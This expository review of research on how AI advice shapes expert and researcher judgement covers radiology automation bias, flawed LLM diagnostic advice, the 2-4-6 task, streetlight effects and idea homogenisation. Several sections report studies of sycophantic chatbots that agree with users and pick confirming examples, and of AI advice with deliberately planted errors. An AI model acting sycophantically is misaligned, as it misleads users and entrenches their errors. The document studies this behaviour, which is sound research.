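A later simulation found a weaker effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before making their own decision, and about as often when they saw it afterwards. The rate was 42% for the least experienced and 30% for the most experienced, but each of those groups had only two people.

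Wrong advice can mislead people even when they don't think it came from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it carried an AI label. Inaccurate advice made clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it had. Some apparent deference to AI may therefore be deference to any suggestion.

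These studies mostly concern commission errors, in which people follow a wrong suggestion. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested for omission errors, in which people miss what the machine didn't flag. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Of 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

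Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images about 6% less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Such a small drop probably can't explain most of the missed cancers. The readers may have looked at the same spots and found them less worrying because the AI hadn't marked them.

Some of the missed cancers may instead reflect a general reluctance to flag anything in the second round, which was always the one with AI. In that round, readers also raised fewer false alarms on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, correctly dismissing them 39% of the time, up from 21%. The AI's scores could have contributed to this reluctance to flag cases. In one healthy case shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did when the AI marked three areas and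 scored none of them above 35% for suspicion.

Records from ordinary clinical work support the same conclusion as the missed cancers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Yet follow-up scans were more likely to support them when they overrode a negative result than when they overrode a positive one. Disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off, which could mean radiologists had learned when to trust it or had stopped questioning it.

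### Physicians advised by language models

A radiology tool gives a score or a category, whereas an LLM can give a diagnosis with supporting reasons, in the same confident prose that researchers get from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

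Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages may understate the harm in the cases with flawed advice. If the scores cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

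The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to flawed AI advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also had no group working without AI, so the physicians given flawed advice may have done better or worse than they would have on their own.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions before seeing an LLM's answers with cited sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

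When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%). When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (51.0% to 78.4%). So physicians rejected good advice about as often as they gave in to bad advice. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one of the cited sources supported the AI's answer:

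| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians checked the sources rather than simply deferring, and checking usually helped. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of those who had been right changed their minds. A researcher who follows an LLM's citation to a real paper on enzyme inhibitors could make the same mistake, because the paper may be sound but irrelevant to her compound.

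The last column covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive or unsupportive sources at random. Some questions may have been confusing in a way that made both the source and the wrong answer look convincing. Physicians who already found the AI's answer persuasive may also have read its sources less critically.

Copying may be less common in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which specialists worked with or without a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, and the researchers took this as strong evidence that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's content directly. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians usually reached the same conclusions.

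### When experts ignore good advice

Experts don't always stay close to a machine's answer. If they did, giving them a very accurate machine would make them very accurate too, and often it doesn't. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians and found that giving some of them access to an LLM did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The LLM working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

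Newer systems have helped more. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined how such gains get lost. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They then compared the estimates with the pooled judgement of five specialists.

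By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their estimates.

The average hides both gains and losses in accuracy. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also tended to help radiologists who had been unsure and to reduce the accuracy of those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the disease.

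To explain this pattern, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information:

log of final odds = b × log of the AI's evidence + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

The AI's evidence is a ratio, which equals 9 if the AI's prediction is nine times as likely for a patient with the disease as for one without it. Someone who combines two independent sources correctly gives each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI an estimated weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.01.

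Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 20% likely, and the AI's finding is nine times as likely in a patient who has the disease as in one who doesn't. If the two sources are independent, the probability should rise to 69%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to 34%.

The radiologists had seen figures on the AI's performance and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% said afterwards that they considered it inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

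Underweighting alone would not make anyone worse off, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still improves. The harm came from the radiologists also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If the AI gives a 30% chance of a disease that few patients have, its prediction looks like new evidence for the disease, but it may be based on a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. On average, radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas combining the two correctly would have lowered them.

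Experts who give an AI too little weight can still be misled by it. Suppose a radiologist correctly suspects a disease and puts its probability at 70%, but the AI wrongly produces strong evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 50. Giving the AI full weight would lower the estimate to about 4%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it falls only to 43%, but the radiologist would still conclude that the disease is probably absent. This is one reason studies of wrong advice can find large effects even though experts underweight AI overall.

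Other experts also hold on to their own views. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their initial assessments, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Clear cases of automation bias made up about 7%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) likewise found that people gave AI advice too little weight, and suggests they gave it more when they believed the AI was more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

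So experts often stay close to their own first answer. The pathologists had already made an assessment when they saw the AI's suggestion, as had the dermatology physicians who rejected correct advice. A biologist who has spent years on DNA damage may dismiss a good suggestion about an enzyme for the same reason. A student who asks the LLM before forming a view has no earlier answer to defend.

### From a diagnosis to a research question

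These studies could count how often people followed wrong advice because researchers can check a diagnosis, at least against expert opinion. They have no similar way to check the choice of a research question. If the biologist tests the enzyme hypothesis and it fails, the test may still have been the best use of her week. The rate at which radiologists followed altered advice, about a third of the time, is therefore weak evidence of how often an LLM would lead her to a poor choice of study. The diagnostic experiments also gave wrong advice far more often than a good AI normally would, sometimes in half of the cases.

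Diagnosis also has a deadline, while the biologist can think for a month. The evidence that this extra time protects her from a hasty first answer is weak. Röseler and colleagues found that giving people less time did not move their estimates closer to the anchor. Among the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although it seemed to make the errors more severe. Extra time will probably help the biologist only if she uses it to look for other explanations or to collect data.

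The radiologists and dermatology physicians usually chose from a fixed list of answers, which showed them the alternatives. The biologist has no such list and has to think of DNA damage herself. If selective recall is real, an early answer could therefore do more harm in research than in these experiments, but none of the experiments tested this.

Researchers who use LLMs seem likely to make the same mistake of counting shared evidence twice. An LLM has learned from much of the same literature that the biologist has read. If she favours the enzyme because of a well-known review article and the LLM then names it too, the LLM's answer may add very little evidence, since it could be based on the same article. Agarwal and colleagues found this mistake among professionals who knew that the AI had used the same X-ray. A biologist usually can't tell which papers an LLM's answer is based on, so she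 is less likely to notice the overlap.

An answer may change what the biologist believes without changing what she does. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that irrelevant numbers had a large effect on doctors' estimates of risk, but the doctors chose the same treatments whether the number was high or low. Similarly, an LLM might anchor the biologist and raise her estimate from 60% to 80%, but she should still run the test because both figures are below her 90% break-even point.

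## Do people test fewer alternatives after an assured or agreeable answer?

A biologist who thinks the enzyme hypothesis is 80% likely to be true should still test it, and she has to choose how. She could try another compound that blocks the enzyme and see whether the cells stop dividing, or try one that leaves the enzyme alone and see whether they keep dividing. People tend to prefer the first kind of test, and an LLM that agrees with her might strengthen that preference. Psychologists have studied this preference since 1960 with a simple number game.

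### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind and asked them to discover it. They wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

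Most students thought of something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two", and tried triples like 8-10-12. Every triple of that kind also fits the true rule, so Wason kept saying yes. The six students who got the rule right at their first announcement had tried eight triples on average, compared with fewer than four for the 22 who announced a wrong one. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted the rejected rule more than half the time.

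*Positive testing* means testing a hypothesis only on cases it predicts will succeed. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987), a review of the research, reports that many experiments found people tend to test this way.

They also describe a version of the game by Tweney and colleagues (1980) that people solved far more often. The experimenters called each triple a "DAX" or a "MED" instead of saying whether it fit the rule. Increasing triples were DAX and all others were MED. Players looked for examples of both kinds, as if they had two hypotheses to confirm. They did even less negative testing than usual, but looking for examples of MED led them to triples they would otherwise have neglected. This suggests that a researcher may gain more from having a second hypothesis to work on than from trying to be critical of the first.

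### When positive testing makes sense

Klayman and Ha argued that positive testing is often sensible. Whether it can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. The table shows this for a player who believes the rule is "increases by two".

| True rule | Positive test that would refute the belief | Negative test that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | None | 2-4-7 (fits) |
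| Three even numbers | 1-3-5 (doesn't fit) | 4-6-2 (fits) |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1-3-5 (doesn't fit) | None |

Wason deliberately chose a rule of the first kind, where positive tests always succeed. A researcher usually doesn't know which row she is in. But if her hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have the property, the odds of finding a mistake follow a simple rule:

chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − p) ÷ p

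Here p is the share of all cases that have the property. When the property is rare, positive tests are much more likely to expose a mistake.

Say the biologist has a library of 1,000 compounds, of which 100 stop her cells from dividing. She hypothesizes that these are the compounds that block the enzyme. The library has 100 enzyme blockers, but only 60 of them stop the cells from dividing. If she tests a blocker at random, she has a 40% chance of contradicting her hypothesis. If she tests one of the other 900 compounds, her chance is 40 in 900, or 4.4%. The positive test, testing a blocker, is therefore nine times as likely to prove her wrong.

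Positive testing does not show her that her hypothesis is too narrow. If blocking any of a dozen related enzymes stops the cells, but she suspects only one, every blocker of that enzyme will work and she will never learn about the others. An LLM could lead her into this mistake by giving a very specific explanation. Language models can also make the same mistake, which *Failing to Falsify* (2026) and *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) examine with similar games.

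### When an AI chooses the examples

Batista and Griffiths (2026) adapted the number game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user or provide information that supports the user's view. They recruited 557 adults online to play with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The true rule was "all three numbers are even". The chatbot chose the triples, so participants couldn't try their own as Wason's students had.

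Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot then showed them two new triples, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, four of which appear in the table.

| Version | How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
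|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). The evidence for disconfirming triples is weaker, because their advantage over confirming ones was not statistically significant and their advantage over the default was borderline.

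Random triples worked better than triples chosen to contradict the guess, possibly because a triple that contradicts one guess can still fit similar ones. If someone guessed "increases by two", the disconfirming chatbot might show 2-8-14, which still goes up in equal steps. A random triple such as 40-6-18 would rule out both equal steps and increasing order. Batista and Griffiths did not test this explanation.

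Participants given random triples became much less confident, which was mostly justified because about 70% of them still had the wrong rule at the end. Participants who used the confirming chatbot and failed to find the rule became 10.5 points more confident on average.

In the fifth version, the chatbot praised participants' thinking and tried to make them feel intelligent, but had no instructions on which triples to show. Of these participants, 11.8% found the rule, compared with 5.9% for the default. There is therefore no sign that praise made people less likely to find the rule, and the low success rates seem to be due mostly to the choice of examples. The experiment mainly varied content. It varied agreeable wording in one version and never varied the chatbot's stated confidence.

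Participants typically spent 5.4 minutes on the study and earned $1.10, so they had little reason to think hard. More of them also dropped out when the triples were random, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming version. Dropout probably doesn't explain the gap in discovery. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, its success rate would still have been about 24%.

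A more serious limit is that participants could not run their own tests. The experiment shows that people learn less when an AI picks examples to suit their guess, but not whether they would have tested fewer alternatives when choosing for themselves.

### Why true examples can mislead

Every triple in the confirming version was a true example of the rule. Batista and Griffiths explain mathematically how true examples can still make people more confident in a wrong answer.

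Suppose a player sees 2-4-6 and thinks two rules are equally likely. The narrow rule fits 10 triples. The broad rule, which is the true one, fits 50, including those 10.

In the first case, the AI picks at random from the triples that fit the true rule. Each of the 10 shared triples then has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing if the narrow rule is true, but only a 1 in 50 chance if the broad rule is true. Each one the player sees should multiply the odds on the narrow rule by five, raising the player's belief in it from 50% to 83% after one triple and to 96% after two.

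This reasoning is sound and would rarely mislead her. Since the broad rule is true, 40 of the 50 possible triples would refute the narrow rule, so the chance that two random picks both fit the narrow rule is (10 ÷ 50)², or 4%.

Suppose she now tells the AI she favours the narrow rule, and it picks from the 10 triples that fit her guess, so both triples are certain to fit. If she reasons as before, she ends up 96% sure of a false rule. But the AI would have picked from the same 10 triples whichever rule was true, so its examples are not evidence for either rule, and her belief should have stayed at 50%. She can make this mistake without being biased or careless if she is wrong about how the AI chose its examples.

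Batista and Griffiths also show what happens to a whole population of such players. Suppose half of them state the narrow rule and half the broad one, and the AI gives each player one triple that fits the rule they stated. Those who stated the narrow rule now believe in it at 83%. Of those who stated the broad rule, a fifth happen to see a shared triple and also go to 83%, while the rest see a triple that refutes the narrow rule and drop to zero. The average belief in the narrow rule is then:

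½ × 83% + ½ × (⅕ × 83%) = 50%

Individual players have become surer, but their average belief in the narrow rule is exactly where it started, so on average they are no nearer the truth. If the AI had picked from the triples that fit the true rule, that average would have fallen to about 17%.

Participants in the experiment gained much less confidence than the players in this example, perhaps because they were fairly sure of their guesses from the start or treated each triple as weak evidence.

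A researcher can run into the same problem with real papers. Suppose the biologist asks an LLM for evidence that her compound blocks the enzyme and gets two sound papers. If the enzyme is well studied, the LLM could probably have found two such papers even if the compound damages DNA instead. A more open question, such as how compounds of this type stop cell division, would make the answer more informative. But people don't naturally ask open questions. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky (2025) in which people searching online typed narrow queries such as "caffeine health risks" and didn't notice that this skewed the results.

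*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) warns that a researcher who tells an AI agent what she expects to find may influence how it analyses her data.

### Agreeable advice in longer tasks

Unlike the players in the number game, people using a chatbot for real work can question its advice and try things out. Two experiments that allowed this led to different conclusions about sycophancy.

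In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. They used a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas for one program and one that corrected them for the other.

Students closed 49.3% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one when they used the correcting chatbot, but only 4.8% when they used the agreeable one. They asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on them to a similar degree, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them. One student, who said "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," got the agreeable chatbot's approval for an irrelevant fix and then spent several rounds trying to make the code run.

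This is closer to research than the number game, because the students had their own hypotheses and could test them. But the correcting chatbot was given information based on the planted errors, so it gave students better information as well as agreeing with them less. No students worked without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the agreeable one misled students or just failed to help them.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI, and its results are more reassuring. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money and forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, then made their choice either straight away or after talking to an AI.

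The ordinary AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together with it than without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the AI to push people further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people's choices together less, but still didn't push them further apart than they were without AI. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary AI made people slightly more accurate.

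The two results are compatible. The ordinary AI in this study still raised some arguments against the person's view, whereas the confirming chatbot in the number game showed people nothing that contradicted their guess. People may also have learned to discount flattery. In the two-rule example, a player who knows the AI picks triples to suit her will correctly stay at 50%. Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, which fits this explanation.

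However, their tasks measured how far people leaned toward one of two options, and nobody had to think of a third. A biologist torn between two enzymes might get balanced advice from an LLM about both and still never consider DNA damage. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best choice, which could discourage a researcher from looking further.

### When one fairly good option is known

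Even a true answer that isn't meant to please anyone can narrow a search. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a game about hunting for gems. The title refers to someone who searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

The 180 participants, mostly students, played in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% of the time), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). Diamonds were worth the most and topazes the least. Players took turns to choose a mountain, then saw what everyone had found and chose again. They earned the full value of their gem both times, even if others chose the same mountain. In some rounds, the researchers revealed one mountain's gem at the start.

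Revealing a ruby reduced the share of the other mountains that groups tried by 38.6 percentage points compared with rounds in which nothing was revealed. When there was a diamond to find, their chance of finding it fell by 56%, and group earnings fell by about 5%. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect.

The players weren't being irrational. In one version of the game, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. A player who takes the known ruby twice earns 12. If she tries an unknown mountain first, she can expect 4 from it:

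0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4

On her second turn she takes the diamond if she found one and the ruby if she didn't, which is worth 7 on average:

0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 6 = 7

Exploring therefore earns her 11 in total, one less than staying with the ruby.

When nothing is revealed, the five players have no known ruby to choose, so they do best by spreading out over the five mountains. They still expect 4 each on the first turn, but there is a 67% chance that at least one of them finds a diamond, and everyone can then move to the best gem. Each player therefore expects about 9 on the second turn, for a total of 13. This is about 1 more than they expect when given true and useful information about the ruby.

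Better calibrated AI answers would not solve this problem. The players knew exactly what the ruby was worth, and each was better off letting someone else take the risk of exploring. Thousands of biologists could face a similar situation if they ask the same LLM about the same disease and get the same fairly good lead.

Competition reduced the effect. In a version where a mountain became worthless if more than three players chose it, revealing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, though groups still explored less. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared. Science may not be competitive enough for this to help much, since Hoelzemann and colleagues cite evidence that the second project to reach a finding gets about 79% as many citations as the first.

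The researchers also looked for the effect in real science, using records of research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. When the best gene found before 2000 was only moderately promising, a disease was 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough afterwards than when all the early leads were weak. Breakthroughs also came an average of 2.8 years later.

Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, is one example. A 1982 study found a moderate link between the disease and the gene APOA1, and researchers concentrated on that lead. They didn't identify the true cause, a different gene, ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, the early leads were weak, so scientists searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991.

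Diseases with moderate early leads might be harder to solve for other reasons. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to examine them first whether or not they are important for a given disease. The result still held. However, the database's score for a gene depends partly on how many sources support its link to the disease, so a gene may seem "moderately promising" partly because many people chose to study it.

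Neither the game nor the gene records involved AI. The game varied which facts players had, but those facts were always certain. An AI's suggestion is less reliable than a revealed gem, so its stated confidence could matter. An overconfident answer could make a weak lead look fairly good and draw researchers to it. A version of the game that gave players uncertain tips, worded with more or less confidence, would test this directly.

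### Do AI suggestions make people's ideas more alike?

If many people get their ideas from the same few models, each person could have better ideas while the group's ideas become less varied. The best-known early evidence comes from an experiment on story writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

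Readers judged stories by writers with access to five AI ideas to be 8.1% more novel than stories written without AI. The gains went mainly to the less creative writers. But the stories written with AI were also more alike. On a 100-point similarity scale, they moved closer to their group's average by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with five, so offering more ideas did little to restore variety. These shifts are small, but they are about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI, which differed by only 8.1 points from the least to the most typical.

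Doshi and Hauser varied whether people could see AI ideas and how many they could see, but not how confident or agreeable the AI was. Their result is therefore about the content of the ideas, and hesitant suggestions could have produced it just as easily.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes similar results from other tasks. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had ideas more similar to one another's than people who brainstormed without it. Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024) found that each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each GPT-4 essay did.

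One reason may be that different people know different things, while repeated answers from one model all draw on the same knowledge. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), who identify this shared knowledge as a barrier to variety. If so, asking an LLM for a second opinion is less useful than asking a second colleague, even when the LLM's individual ideas are better.

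Later experiments show that the loss of variety depends on the task and on what the AI does. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared an AI that made suggestions with one that asked questions. People who answered questions finished with more varied ideas than they started with. Suggestions narrowed people's ideas when they thought of new uses for an object but not when they invented products, perhaps because inventing a product requires them to identify a need themselves.

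*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found that groups combining humans and Gemini 2.5 agents outperformed all-human and all-AI groups, and settled on good solutions faster. Groups that combined two different AI models showed a similar benefit but did less well than groups that included people. This suggests that part of the advantage came from mixing different kinds of thinker, which one model advising everyone can't provide.

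So it isn't always bad for a group to converge, and when it converges may matter more than whether it does. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites research on problem-solving in which groups did better when they kept a pool of independent ideas long enough to compare them. Limited contact between subgroups helped for this reason. Similarly, in the gem game, five players who first spread out and then gathered at the best mountain earned more than five who gathered at once.

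In most of these experiments, a person was in charge and an AI assisted, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out. The results may not apply to research in which AI agents do most of the work and a scientist steps in at one or two points.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to scientific hypotheses, even when a person is in charge. Researchers usually measure variety by using software to convert each text into numbers and checking how close the numbers are. This can miss differences that a human reader would notice, such as the one between "The compound blocks the enzyme" and "the compound activates the enzyme". The wording is nearly identical, but the two statements predict opposite results and call for different follow-up studies. Two research plans can also be worded very differently and still test the same explanation. To find out whether AI narrows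 the range of hypotheses, researchers would need to compare what the hypotheses predict.

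## Which AI-proposed hypotheses are scientists willing to pursue?

An AI's suggestions can narrow research only if scientists take them up. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent scientists AI-generated hypotheses about questions from the scientists' own papers and asked which ones they would pursue. This task is closer to choosing a next study than answering trivia or reading mammograms is, but the survey recorded scientists' intentions, not the studies that followed.

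### How the survey worked

The researchers started with 121,640 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. About two-thirds were in biology, and the rest were in medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. An AI model extracted each paper's hypotheses and wrote a separate summary of the background and the question. The researchers discarded summaries that came too close to revealing the authors' hypotheses. They then had 26 models propose hypotheses from the remaining summaries, with each model proposing as many per paper as the authors had.

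The researchers gave each author five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Authors rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (how well an experiment could test it) and probability of being true. They also rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to study it for a new paper. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 complete sets of ratings. Respondents and non-respondents had similar publication records, but the researchers couldn't check whether they had similar opinions of AI.

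The survey defined probability as how believable a hypothesis sounded, and participants were told that a probable hypothesis should be intuitive. The rating therefore measures how true a hypothesis seemed to participants, which confident or fluent wording might affect.

### What made scientists more willing

Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings with that scientist's own average, so that generous and harsh raters wouldn't distort the results. When a scientist rated a hypothesis one point higher for probability, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher. The corresponding increase was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

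Suppose the biologist receives two equally feasible hypotheses. She rates the enzyme hypothesis 7 for probability and 3 for novelty. She rates the other, an unusual idea about how cells sense crowding, 4 for probability and 8 for novelty. The enzyme hypothesis gains 3 × 0.31 = 0.93 points from its higher probability, and the unusual idea gains 5 × 0.12 = 0.60 points from its greater novelty. On average, she would be 0.33 points more willing to study the enzyme. An idea would need to be almost eight points more novel, which is the whole length of the scale, to make up for a three-point gap in probability.

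These are associations, so making a hypothesis seem more probable might not make scientists more willing to pursue it. If it did, and if confident wording raised apparent probability by one point, willingness would rise by about a third of a point. The survey can't test the effect of confident wording because every hypothesis was a short, plain statement with no stated confidence.

Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. The researchers used software to score how similar each hypothesis was to the scientist's own, and a score 0.1 higher was associated with 0.13 points more willingness, about as much as an extra point of novelty. They call similarity the strongest single correlate of willingness, but that ranking compares a full unit of similarity with one point on a nine-point scale. The coefficient for similarity was 1.28 with this measure but 0.68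 and 7.9 with two others, so only its direction is reliable.

Attachment to their own ideas could explain this preference, but so could the cost of testing. A laboratory that has studied an enzyme already has the cells and equipment for another study of it. The feasibility rating doesn't reflect this advantage because it measured whether a hypothesis was testable, not how cheaply that scientist could test it. The authors had also already written a paper on the question, so they may have known from their own results which hypotheses were likely to be true.

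Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses, even though they rated them about as highly as junior scientists did. When they rated hypotheses equally, the most cited scientists in a field were 0.16 points less willing to pursue them than the least cited. Most of this difference came from the social sciences, where the gap was 0.51 points, compared with 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology. Senior scientists may distrust AI more, or they may have more projects of their own competing for their time. How much AI featured in a scientist's earlier papers made no detectable difference.

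All participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and nobody rated the same hypotheses presented as a colleague's. Scientists may favour probable and familiar ideas whoever proposes them.

### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Bao and colleagues also checked whether each hypothesis predicted an effect at all.

A *substantive null hypothesis* is a prediction that an expected effect is absent. The biologist has one if she expects that blocking the enzyme won't affect cell division and designs a study to show it. The formal "no difference" statement in most statistical tests doesn't count, because the researcher usually hopes to reject it.

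One example concerns social media and hostility between political parties. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix of political views in people's feeds for six months would not affect their hostility, because that hostility is rooted in stable identities. GPT-4o proposed that showing people more opposing views would reduce hostility. Another model, o3, proposed that doing so would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones. Both models gave sensible hypotheses, but neither proposed that changing the feed might have no effect.

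Authors proposed a substantive null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, while nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In a further test on 10,000 papers, the authors proposed one in 103 papers. Llama 3.1 8B came closest with 33, while GPT-4.1 had 6, o3 had 2 and o1 had 1. The models still proposed fewer than the authors when given the papers' introductions instead of short summaries. Asking many models helped only a little, as at least one of the 26 models proposed a null hypothesis in just 9.4% of the cases where the authors had.

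In the 10,000-paper test, models made null predictions much less often than researchers did, but the absolute difference was small. If every researcher had used a model's hypotheses instead, about one paper in a hundred would have lost its null prediction. That loss could still matter if papers with null predictions stop other laboratories from pursuing effects that don't exist.

Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the gap. The instructions asked the models for "publishable" hypotheses, and journals seldom publish null results, so a model that followed the instructions well might avoid predicting them. The human researchers also had data, and researchers sometimes present a result as something they had predicted, so some of the human null hypotheses may have started as failed attempts to find an effect.

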